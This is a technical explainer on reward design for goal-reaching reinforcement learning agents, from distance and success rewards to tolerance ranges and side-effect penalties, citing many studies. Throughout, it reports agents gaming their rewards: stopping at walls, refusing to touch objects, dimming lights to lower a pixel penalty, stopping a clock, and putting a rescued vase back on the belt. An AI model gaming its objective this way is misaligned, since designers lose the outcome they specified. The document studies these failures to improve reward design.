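The model has no obstacles, but a distance reward can go wrong when there are some. Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on a large grid, with its goal at (4, 0). It moves one square at a time, and a wall fills the five squares from (2, −2) to (2, 2). The distance to the goal is the number of squares across plus the number up or down, ignoring the wall.

One move to the right takes the agent to (1, 0), which is 3 squares from the goal and directly in front of the wall. The shortest route around the wall takes ten moves in total and passes through (1, 3), which is 6 squares from the goal. Under the distance reward, waiting at (1, 0) scores −3 per step. Waiting one square along the wall scores −4 per step, and waiting three squares along scores −6. The full detour scores −33 in total and 0 per step after that, so it beats waiting at (1, 0) in any episode longer than 11 steps.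 But an agent that learns by small improvements is unlikely to find the detour, because every small change from waiting at (1, 0) lowers the score.

Rewarding progress instead of position does not remove the trap. If each step's reward is the reduction in distance, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. The agent gets a total of 1 for stopping at the wall, −2 for stopping at (1, 3) and 4 for reaching the goal.

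Suppose the agent learns from success instead, and the success region contains only the goal square. In a 50-step episode, waiting at the wall and wandering off to (1, 3) both score −50, while the detour scores −9. The agent has no incentive to stay at the wall, but the scores don't guide it around the wall either. If it moves at random, it has a 1 in 32,768 chance of reaching the goal within ten moves, and every episode gets the same score until it first reaches the goal.

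### Learning from the goal it actually reached

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from episodes that fail. Suppose the agent on the grid aims for (4, 0) and, after ten moves, arrives at (1, 3) for the first time. Hindsight experience replay then works like this:

1. The agent stores every move with the state before it, the state after it, the goal (4, 0) and the reward. All ten rewards are −1.
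2. It copies the ten entries and replaces the goal with (1, 3), the square it actually reached.
3. It recomputes the rewards for the new goal, so the last move now earns 0.
4. It trains on both sets of entries.

The relabelled entries are valid evidence because the goal affects which moves the agent chooses but not what those moves do. The learning algorithm has to be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. Because the goal is an input to the policy, what the agent learns about reaching (1, 3) partly carries over to nearby goals. As the agent improves, it tends to reach harder squares and so practises harder goals.

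Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on a puzzle in which an agent flips a row of bits, one at a time, to match a target pattern. A standard algorithm with the success reward solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised this to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. A distance reward also solves this puzzle, since every correct flip reduces the distance.

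They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. An episode succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal, or 20 cm for sliding. Without relabelling, the agent learned none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting new states led to some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the agent learned all three almost perfectly, although sliding required four or eight extra goals per move, drawn from states later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the policy for picking up a box succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the observed positions.

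The same paper replaced the success reward with several rewards based on distance, some for position and some for progress. None of them solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling, and some agents learned not to touch the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the distance rewards failed because they measured something different from success at the end of the episode, and because they penalised the agent for moving the box the wrong way.

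This was strong evidence against simple distance rewards on those tasks, but the result doesn't hold everywhere. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Feedback on the direction and size of each turn sped up learning, although an agent given only a constant penalty per step and a bonus for success performed equally well by the end. In *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025), a standard method did much worse than a new one on two robot-arm reaching tasks with sparse rewards. Using the negative distance to the target as the standard method's reward made the gap 3.6 times smaller. Moving closer is nearly always right when an arm is reaching for a point, but to push a box, the arm may first have to go round behind it.

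Relabelling has limits too. For the pick-up task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these favourable starts, and relabelling alone then failed every time. In *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain more generally that practice on reached goals helps only if those goals are close enough to the ones the designer wants. For example, an agent that never gets round the wall learns to reach only the squares on the wrong side of it.

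### Distance rewards that push away from dead ends

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward and tried to remove its traps. Their method runs two episodes with the same start and the same goal. Each episode then treats the place where the other one ended as an "anti-goal" to avoid. If an episode ends in state s, and the other ended at a, its reward is

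1 if d(s, g) ≤ e, and otherwise the smaller of 0 and d(s, a) − d(s, g)

On the grid, suppose that the other episode ended at the wall, at (1, 0):

| Where this episode ends | Distance to the goal | Plain distance reward | Self-balancing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), at the wall | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| (1, 2), along the wall | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| (1, 3), just past its end | 6 | −6 | −3 |
| (2, 3), going round | 5 | −5 | −1 |
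| (3, 3), on the far side | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| (4, 0), the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the plain distance reward, the agent's score has to get worse before it can improve. With the self-balancing reward, moving along the wall brings no extra penalty, and going round the end raises the reward immediately. When it updates the policy, the method usually leaves out whichever of the two episodes ended closer to the goal, unless that episode succeeded or the two ended near each other. Without this exclusion, the agent would keep learning from episodes that ended at the wall.

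The reward is "self-balancing" because the extra term fades as the agent improves. Once the other episode ends at the goal, the two distances cancel, leaving a pure success reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Trott and colleagues compared four methods in two simulated mazes where the direct route runs into a wall. In one the agent moved a point, and in the other it steered a four-legged robot called an ant. The table shows how many of five training runs found the goal:

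| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| Success reward with hindsight relabelling | 1 | 3 |
| Success reward with a curiosity bonus | 1 | 2 |
| Self-balancing reward | 5 | 5 |

Five runs is a small sample, but the plain distance reward and the self-balancing reward produced completely different results in both mazes. The three relabelling runs that found the goal in the ant maze never learned to reach it reliably.

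A distance reward can trap an agent even when no wall is in its way. In another task from Trott and colleagues, the agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid and switches squares on or off to copy a picture. Early in training its choices are nearly random, so switching a square on usually makes the grid less like the picture. Agents with the plain distance reward learned to stop switching squares and made no progress. Agents trained with the self-balancing reward or with hindsight relabelling solved the task. Trott and colleagues also trained agents to build structures in the game Minecraft. Those with the plain distance reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes, while those with the self-balancing reward learned to build with high accuracy.

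The method needs pairs of episodes with the same start and goal, which are easy to arrange in a simulator but harder on a physical robot. It also has a setting for how often to learn from the episode that ended closer to the goal. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the route scores worse than the dead end, good results depended on choosing that setting carefully.

### Choosing goals along the way

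Another approach keeps the success reward and gives the agent easier goals to practise on before it attempts the real one. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose these goals from states that the agent has already reached. Let V(x, y) be minus the number of steps that the agent expects to need from x to y, and let σ(x, y) be its uncertainty about that number, which comes from disagreement among several networks. For a start s₀ and a final goal g*, the agent practises the goal g with the highest value of

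α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)]

The first bracket favours goals that the agent can probably reach but hasn't mastered. The second favours goals that seem close to the final one, or whose distance from it is still unclear. The method raises α to make the goals easier when the agent fails too often, and lowers it when the agent succeeds too often. A success rate of about 50% worked best.

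On the grid, suppose the agent's estimates have become accurate and σ is zero. The square at the wall is nine moves from the goal by the real route, so with α = 0.1 it scores 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−9) = −8.2. The square at (1, 3) is six moves away and scores −5.8, so the agent practises reaching (1, 3). Straight-line distance would rank the square at the wall first.

The second bracket matters most when there are many directions to explore. If covering one dimension takes 10 cells, covering two takes 100 and covering six takes a million. In random mazes, methods that only looked for new, reachable goals failed beyond three dimensions, even after 50 million steps, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six. On tasks with an ant and a robot arm, DISCOVER also learned faster than the other ways of choosing goals, including the version of hindsight relabelling that always aims for the final goal.

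Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tried replacing the learned estimate V(g, g*) with straight-line distance. This made exploration slightly faster in a hard ant maze, even though straight-line distance ignores walls. Distance is safer for choosing goals than as a reward because it affects only which goals the agent practises. A poor choice wastes some episodes but does not change what counts as success.

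### Learning what counts as close

Agents can also learn a measure of closeness from their own experience. In contrastive reinforcement learning, one network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scores how well a state-action pair matches a goal by taking the inner product of the two lists. Training raises the score when the goal is a state the agent reached later in the same episode and lowers it when the goal comes from elsewhere. The policy then favours actions with high scores, and the designer doesn't have to supply a distance or a tolerance.

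A related family of methods learns temporal distance, the number of steps from one state to another. This distance can differ by direction, since climbing down from a ledge may take one step and getting back up may take twenty. It must satisfy the triangle inequality, so going from A to C can't take longer than going from A to B and then from B to C. This rule helps an agent combine parts of different episodes into a route it has never travelled. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, report that contrastive methods struggle to combine episodes this way, while temporal-distance methods struggle in noisy settings with many variables. Their method combines the two approaches and reduces both weaknesses.

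A learned measure of closeness can work where a hand-made distance doesn't. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a contrastive agent one difficult goal, such as putting a peg in a hole or a lid on a box. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on any of the three robot tasks. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid and 15,895 with the peg. A standard algorithm with a dense, hand-made reward rarely reached the goal, although its reward kept rising during training. Liu and colleagues don't know why the contrastive agent explores so well.

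The comparison is less one-sided across a wider set of tasks. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared a contrastive agent without a reward function to agents trained on dense rewards that experts wrote for each task. The contrastive agent did at least as well on 12 of 18 tasks. It matched or beat the agents trained on dense rewards where agents choose from a fixed list of actions, but fell behind in continuous control, such as steering a robot's joints. Part of that gap may come from the training algorithm, since an older contrastive method scored 0.92 on the single-agent continuous tasks and the new one scored 0.81.

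Their results also suggest that learned closeness helps more as tasks get harder. In a puzzle where several agents must each complete a connection on a shared grid, both approaches succeeded about 91% of the time with 3 agents. With 23 agents, the contrastive method succeeded 10.7% of the time and the dense reward 0.6%. On two tasks, Osman and colleagues tried seven reasonable reward functions and seven reasonable goal descriptions. The choice of reward function changed the results far more, so specifying a goal is less risky for a designer who is unsure of the details.

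Learned distances are still imperfect. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) looked at places in a U-shaped maze where heading straight for the goal conflicts with the shortest route. The distance learned by a standard contrastive agent pointed the right way in 64.7% of these cases. Their method, which gives the policy the direction and distance of the goal in the learned space instead of the goal's coordinates, raised this to 70.9%.

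They tested the method with and without waypoints, which are visited states that the agent aims for during training. These are success rates in per cent at the end of training on five of their nine tasks:

| Task | Standard contrastive | Learned direction | Learned direction and waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 18.3 | 28.4 | 29.9 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |
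| Ant pushing a block aside | 45.6 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, easy version | 4.4 | 74.2 | 55.4 |
| Ant moving a ball | 22.6 | 21.4 | 12.9 |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and some vary so much between runs that small differences mean little. The pattern still agrees with the DISCOVER results. Waypoints help when the agent rarely reaches the final goal early in training, as with the humanoid, but otherwise tend to divert it from that goal. In a room with no obstacles, they lowered average success during training from 97% to 87%. Several tasks remain hard for every method compared.

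### Starting with a wide tolerance

A designer can also make a success reward easier to learn from with a tolerance curriculum, which starts with a wide target region and narrows it as the agent improves. In the model that Vastola and colleagues solved, the agent gets almost no signal if the target is too narrow and a weak signal everywhere if it is too wide. Their equations imply that the agent learns fastest when the effective width is 1/√3, or about 58%, of the remaining error, so the width should halve each time the error halves.

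This nearly removes the penalty for starting far away. If the width follows the rule but never drops below its original value, moving the start from three original widths away to six makes learning take about 6 times as long, compared with 119,000 times at a fixed width. Vastola and colleagues found that curricula bring only marginal benefits with a distance reward, because the agent already gets a useful signal from any starting point.

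Starting with a wide target also helps when the objective penalises effort. An agent that loses reward for effort and almost never hits the target may learn to do nothing, much as some robot arms learned not to touch the box. In the simplest version of the model, the do-nothing solution can't exist while the effective width is more than about 38% of the distance from doing nothing to the target. The designer should keep the target at least that wide until the agent has moved well towards it, because the agent can still return to doing nothing if the target narrows too soon.

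In practice the designer doesn't know the remaining error and has to judge it from the agent's success rate. The simulations in the paper varied how randomly the agent acted instead of varying the tolerance, which has the same effect in this model. The two differ on a real task, because more random actions change only what the agent tries, while a wider tolerance changes what counts as success.

A wide tolerance can therefore bring back the problem with distance rewards. If the agent succeeds anywhere within 3 squares of the goal, then (1, 0) counts as a success, and the agent learns to stop at the wall. When the tolerance narrows to 2 squares, it starts failing again and has learned nothing about the way round. Measuring the tolerance in moves along the real route avoids this. Every square within three moves of the goal lies beyond the wall, so the agent must find its way round to succeed,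 but it can do so in seven moves instead of ten.

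## What does a goal-reaching agent leave alone once it has arrived?

Even after an agent has learned to reach its goal reliably, the reward determines where it stops and what else it changes on the way. An agent with a distance reward keeps correcting until it is exactly on the goal. An agent with a success reward has no reason to prefer one part of the success region to another, so it leaves harmless differences alone, but where it stops can cause trouble if it has another task to do next.

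### Ten steps along a line

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a number line and its goal is 10. At each step it moves one unit or stays put. The tolerance is 1, so the success region runs from 9 to 11. These are the total rewards for a 50-step episode:

| What the agent does | Distance reward | Success reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 9 | −86 | −8 |
| Stops at 10 | −45 | −8 |
| Stops at 11 | −85 | −8 |
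| Keeps moving between 9 and 11 | −65 | −8 |

With the distance reward, the agent loses 1 per step while waiting at 9, so it moves on to 10 and stays there. With the success reward, all four outcomes earn the same reward, so the agent may stop at 9 or pace back and forth, depending on chance details of training.

A small penalty of 0.1 per move breaks the tie. Stopping at 9 then scores −8.9, stopping at 10 scores −9 and pacing scores −13. The agent therefore stops at the near edge, much as a process controller with a secondary objective settles at the edge of its zone. An agent that starts at 20 stops at 11, and one that starts inside the region doesn't move.

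Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, saw a similar effect in a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point. With the usual 5 cm tolerance, the arm stopped improving once it was within that distance of the target. It kept getting closer with an exact-match reward, which is given only when the agent's observation is identical to the goal. Exact matches almost never happen by chance, so the agent relied on hindsight relabelling to learn. Each experiment used only two random seeds, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

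Most agents also discount future rewards, so that a reward k steps ahead counts for only γᵏ of its value, where γ is below 1. Suppose an agent gets R₋ for each step outside the success region and R₊ for each step inside, and stays inside once it arrives. Lin and colleagues show that its discounted total is

[γⁿ(R₊ − R₋) + R₋] / (1 − γ)

where n is the number of steps before the first success. The agent can change only n, so it takes the quickest way into the region, and its position inside makes no difference.

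Discounting can also make a point target behave like a range if moving carries a large enough penalty. Suppose the penalty at each step is the squared distance from a target of 10, γ is 0.9 and each move adds a one-off penalty of 20. Moving from 8 to 9 reduces the penalty from 4 to 1 on every later step, which lowers the discounted total by 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so the agent moves. Moving from 9 to 10 would lower it by only 10, so the agent stops at 9 and continues to incur a penalty of 1 per step.

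Many designers end the episode as soon as the agent succeeds. Even an agent with a distance reward then has no reason to go beyond 9, because the penalties end with the episode. It also gets no practice inside the region, so its behaviour is hard to predict if someone leaves it running after it arrives.

Ending the episode when the agent reaches the goal can teach it to stay away if the rewards are positive. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 − d/10, where d is the distance to the goal. Entering the region at 9 ends the episode with a total of 4.5, while waiting at 8 until time runs out gives 37.2, so the agent learns to stop just outside the region.

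### Choosing what counts

A robot's state may have hundreds of numbers, so designers usually define the goal on a few features. A mapping p extracts these features from each state s, and the success region is the set of states for which p(s) is within the tolerance of the goal. Anything p leaves out has no effect on whether a state counts as a success, so the agent is indifferent to it.

Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, trained a simulated two-legged robot called Cassie to walk by reaching a sequence of goals. Cassie's state has 67 numbers, but each goal specifies only three, the coordinates of the pelvis. The robot learned to pass through 19 pelvis positions taken from a demonstration, covering 15 metres. Its pelvis followed the demonstrated path closely, but its feet moved very differently than in the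 demonstration.

Leaving a feature out of the goal does not protect it. If the quickest way to the next pelvis position knocks over a lamp, the reward gives the robot no reason to go round it.

### Goals given as pictures

An operator can also specify a goal with a photograph of the finished task, without having to choose features. The simplest score is the squared difference between the current image and the photograph, summed over all pixels. This score makes everything in view part of a point target.

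Suppose the image is 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel errors. A robot has to move a box that covers 100 pixels and is 0.5 brighter than the table. If the box is in completely the wrong place, 200 pixels are wrong by 0.5, and the penalty is 50. If the box is in the right place but the room is 0.1 brighter than in the photograph, all 10,000 pixels are wrong by 0.1, and the penalty is 100. The robot therefore scores worse for placing the box correctly in the brighter room than for misplacing it in the original light. If it could reach the light switch, it would gain more by dimming the room than by moving the box. If someone else's mug, four times the size of the box and just as bright, had moved since the photograph was taken, that would add 200 to the penalty.

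Pixel distance also gives little guidance, because the penalty for the box is 50 whether the box is just clear of its target or on the far side of the table.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) rejected pixel distance because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images. It used a network e to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and rewarded the agent with

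r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

This measures similarity better, but it may not remove the lighting. A network that learns by redrawing whole images has to record anything that changes their appearance.

Several examples of success, unlike a single photograph, can show which differences don't matter. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) trained a classifier to recognise success from five images per task, then used it to reward an agent for arranging a simulated rope. The rope's median distance from the correct shape was 0.27, compared with 0.54 when the reward was based on pixel distance and 0.59 when it was based on distance between compressed images. Pixel distance did fairly well here because the images were clean and the background never changed, but it was a poor measure in the paper's tests with real images and unfamiliar objects.

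Designers who can't measure success exactly have to risk either missing some successes or rewarding some failures. Lin and colleagues compared these errors by deliberately corrupting the rewards for a reaching task. The agent still learned when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply when failures sometimes earned a reward. This is a reason to prefer a success region that is too small over one that is too large.

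The exact-match reward is the extreme case of this. On a simulated rope task with camera images, it did nearly as well as a reward based on the rope's true position, while three rewards based on learned image features failed. Agents with those rewards found images that scored well even though the rope was in the wrong place. An exact match counts lighting as part of the goal, but relabelling takes its goal images from the same episode, when the lighting is unlikely to have changed.

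More recent methods try to remove irrelevant features from the goal or from what the agent sees. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) marks the pixels that belong to the target object and gives the agent this mask instead of a goal photograph. The mask contains no information about lighting or other objects, and it also helps the agent handle objects it hasn't seen before. But something such as a pretrained detector has to find the object first, and the agent depends on its accuracy.

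*DeGuV* (2025) instead learns which pixels to hide while it learns the task, using the fact that distractions don't affect the best policy's expected reward. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) states the more general requirement that a description of a goal should contain enough information to choose the best actions and nothing irrelevant to reaching the goal.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tested its method on tasks with background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera. With background videos not seen in training, the method had the best average score and the best score on four of six tasks. It can still fail if a distraction hides the agent's body. These tasks test whether an agent can learn despite distractions, which is easier than working out from a photograph what the operator wanted.

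### When some successes are dead ends

Ignoring a feature can be a mistake if the next task depends on it. In *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2022), a simulated car moves through a maze at a constant speed and can only steer. Its goals are a series of positions from a demonstration, and they don't specify which way it should face. The car can therefore reach the first goal while facing a wall, and crash before it can turn towards the second. Chenu and colleagues call a success state valid if the agent can go on to the next goal from there, and invalid if it can't.

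Their solution adds a bonus for arriving in a useful state. When the agent reaches goal i in state s, its reward is

1 + V(s, gᵢ₊₁)

where V is the agent's estimate of the reward it will get from the next goal. If V is 0.9 when the car faces down the corridor and 0 when it faces the wall, the two arrivals earn 1.9 and 1. After each success, the agent also continues straight to the next goal for practice, which makes some invalid states valid because it learns to recover from them.

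The full method solved the maze in all 30 trials, within 100,000 training steps. Versions without the bonus did much worse, and three rival methods had not solved the maze after a million steps. The full method was also about 1,000 times faster than a rival at teaching a simulated arm to put an object on a shelf. But training broke down in about 10% of the runs with the arm, and the reported results exclude those runs.

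The later method, which trained Cassie, has no separate bonus. The usual approach ends the episode at each goal, or equivalently sets γ to 0 there, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the agent's score. Chenu and colleagues instead let the episode continue and add the number of the current goal to the state. A step that reaches goal i then has the value

1 + γV(s′, i + 1)

where s′ is the state in which the agent arrives. The next goal's value now also counts for relabelled goals, whereas the bonus in the first method applied only to the original ones. The new method learned the maze and the arm task faster than the first one.

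This gives the agent a preference about ignored features only if they affect later goals. The car learns to arrive facing the right way, while Cassie can still move its feet differently from the demonstration. A target for the full state would also have prevented bad arrivals, but it would have forced the robot to copy every foot movement. Both methods need to restart the agent from states partway through the demonstration, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a physical robot.

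A success region can also include failures. Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, trained robots on tasks such as plugging in an audio cable. A plug can be very close to its target position without being in the socket, so the researchers kept a collection of end states from successful attempts and used a different one as the goal in each episode. The collection started with a few demonstrations and grew whenever the robot succeeded, so it came to cover more of the ways to complete the task.

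### Flat in the middle, sloping outside

A reward can guide an agent towards a range and still leave it free inside. The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, does this with a function called tolerance(). As *dm_control* (2020) explains, the function returns 1 inside a chosen range and, if the designer sets a margin, falls smoothly outside. In the Gaussian version, the reward at distance d outside the range is

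v^((d/m)²)

where m is the margin and v is the reward at that distance. On the number line, with a range of 9 to 11, a margin of 9 and v = 0.1, the agent gets 0.1 at its starting point, 0.56 halfway to the range, 0.97 at 8 and 1 anywhere from 9 to 11. It has a slope to follow until it arrives and no reason to go further.

Designers can multiply several of these terms. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) rewards a simulated running robot for keeping its body within 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) of level and running at a speed of at least 10. A robot that runs at full speed upside down gets 0, whereas averaging the two terms would give it 0.5. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses Control Suite tasks but adds a penalty for the size of each action, which discourages unnecessary movement inside the range.

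### Balloons within 50 km

Loon used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines and steered by changing altitude to catch different winds. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to keep them near a ground station. At distance d in kilometres, leaving aside a term for power use, Bellemare and colleagues set the reward to

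r = 1 if d ≤ 50, and otherwise 0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50)/100)

The reward drops to 0.4 at the edge and halves with every further 100 km. Only horizontal distance counts, as in the Balloon Learning Environment, an open simulator based on the project. The balloons steer only by changing altitude, so a target for altitude would have left them unable to steer.

The controller outperformed Loon's previous one in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific. AI Business, in *The company says this is the first ever deployment of reinforcement learning*, reports that the new controller kept balloons within 50 km of their target 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the old one, a difference of 3.5 hours a day.

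The flat reward worked less well for another type of balloon. Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, found that an agent trained with this reward tried to fly round the edge of the region. In theory, the edge offers a longer route than the centre (314 km instead of 100 km), but a small change in the wind can push a balloon there out of the region.

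Saunders and colleagues replaced the flat part with

r = [1 − tanh(d/20 − 3)] / 2

The new agent's reward is almost 1 at the centre, 0.97 at 25 km and 0.73 at the edge, so it is close to a tolerance range with slightly more reward towards the middle. Both agents spent about 45 steps per flight in the region during training. In winds they hadn't trained on, the new agent averaged 23.2 steps there and the old one 14.1. The new agent reached the region in 49% of those flights, compared with 29% for the old one. The comparison used only one trained agent for each reward, so some of the difference may be luck.

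A strict point target can also keep a balloon in range. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a planner that minimises the squared distance from the station plus a penalty for low battery. They chose squared distance because the planner works by following a slope, and a yes-or-no measure of whether the balloon is in range has none. Over 10,000 simulated flights, the planner kept balloons within 50 km of the station 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a learned controller from the Loon project.

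The planner also scored higher on the learned controller's own reward. Pasetsky and colleagues conclude that the range reward was a reasonable objective and doesn't explain the learned controller's lower score. They couldn't tell whether the controller's network was too limited to represent a better strategy or training had failed to find one. The planner's advantage disappeared when forecast errors were about three times their normal size.

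### Good and bad values in fusion

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which nuclear fusion takes place. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers in a simulator and ran them on a real tokamak in Switzerland. Their rewards rate each error against a "good" and a "bad" reference value. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), about a tokamak in the United States, gives a version of the formula. For an error Δ, it amounts to

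r = min(1, 2/(1 + 19ˣ)), where x = (Δ − good)/(bad − good)

The reward is 1 for any error up to the good value and 0.1 at the bad value. The good value therefore sets the width of the tolerance range. The 2025 paper sets it to zero, which makes the reward a point target:

| Error in plasma shape | Good = 0 cm, bad = 8 cm | Good = 2 cm, bad = 8 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 1 cm | 0.82 | 1 |
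| 2 cm | 0.65 | 1 |
| 4 cm | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 8 cm | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) notes that a loose bad value makes the reward easier to find but precise control harder to learn. If the good value is zero and the bad value is 8 cm, an agent with an error of 6 cm gets a reward of 0.2, enough to show that it is getting closer, but it gains only 0.18 for reducing an error from 1 cm to zero. If the bad value is 2 cm, the same reduction gains it 0.63, but the reward at 6 cm is practically zero.

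Degrave and colleagues consider it reasonable to aim for errors of at most 2 cm in the plasma's shape and 5 kiloamperes in its current. In their first test, the typical errors were 0.75 cm and 0.62 kiloamperes. Their method for reconstructing the plasma's boundary is accurate only to about 1 cm, so it would be hard to tell whether further precision in the shape was real.

They also recommend specifying as little as possible, so that the learning algorithm has more ways to succeed. In one experiment, the controller had to keep two separate droplets of plasma in the machine. The reward covered their positions and currents but left their shapes free. The controller adapted the shapes as the currents rose and held both droplets steady for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

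## What does an agent do when any change from a baseline is penalised?

To stop a robot knocking over a lamp on the way to its goal, a designer could add a penalty for breaking lamps, and more for vases, mugs and windows, but no list would cover everything in a house. Researchers have therefore looked for one general penalty on side effects, which are changes to the world that the task doesn't require. The usual form is

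total reward = r − β × d(s, b)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state and b is the baseline state, the reference against which the penalty measures change. The deviation measure d gives the size of the change, and β is its weight.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to show how heavily to weight the penalty. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the other, the agent's task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty should outweigh the few steps saved by walking into the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

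The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. If d counts differences from that state, the objective has a point target for the whole world, and the agent is penalised even for changes it didn't cause. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that even the moving hands of a clock can add to the penalty. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by stopping the clock.

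### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines and deviation measures in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi forward one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way.

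They compared three deviation measures. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; b), where R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In its undiscounted form, R is 1 if the agent can get from x to y in any number of steps and 0 if it can't. The discounted form gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. Relative reachability is the average, over all states x, of

max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

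so it measures how many options the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of reward functions, and measures the change in how much the agent could earn from each.

A simplified version of the sushi world shows how the first two measures differ. Let the dish be on the first belt square, on the second, off the belt or eaten. The belt runs one way, and the agent can put a dish back only on the second square. From the start, with the dish on the first square, all four conditions are reachable:

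| What happens to the dish | Conditions still reachable | Unreachability of the start | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes it off the belt | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The person eats it | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

The relative reachability penalty is lower if the agent takes the person's meal. The unreachability penalty is the same either way, because the belt has already made the starting state unreachable.

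The experiments had the same result. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for every combination of state and action. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, kept the best-performing one, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On their scale, an agent scored 1 for reaching the goal without interfering and 0 for taking the sushi.

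An agent without a penalty scored 0.8. The two routes earn the same reward, so it sometimes took the sushi by chance. With the starting-state baseline, the relative-reachability and attainable-utility penalties both scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. Since 0 was the best result from eight weights, a poor choice of weight doesn't explain it. But interfering took no extra steps, so the test doesn't show how many extra steps an agent would take to interfere.

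The agent penalised for unreachability avoided interference only because its penalty was already at the maximum. In another world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right or into a corner where the box gets stuck. Both moves make the starting state unreachable, so both get the maximum penalty. The agent therefore took the shorter route, which pushed the box into the corner. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. The other two measures scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner rules out many more states than pushing it to the right.

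### Baselines that move with the world

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. In that state the person has eaten the sushi too, so leaving the dish alone adds nothing to the penalty. All three measures reached near-optimal scores in the sushi world with this baseline.

When the task is to prevent something, penalising any change from a baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its work afterwards, which is called offsetting. In the vase world, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so from then on an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the baseline vase breaks after step 4 of a 20-step episode, and the agent loses 1 for every later step on which its vase is intact. If the agent rescues the vase and stops, its total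 is 50 − 16 = 34. If it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, and the vase breaks after step 6, its total is 48. Several of the trained agents did put the vase back, although an agent without a penalty scored 0.98.

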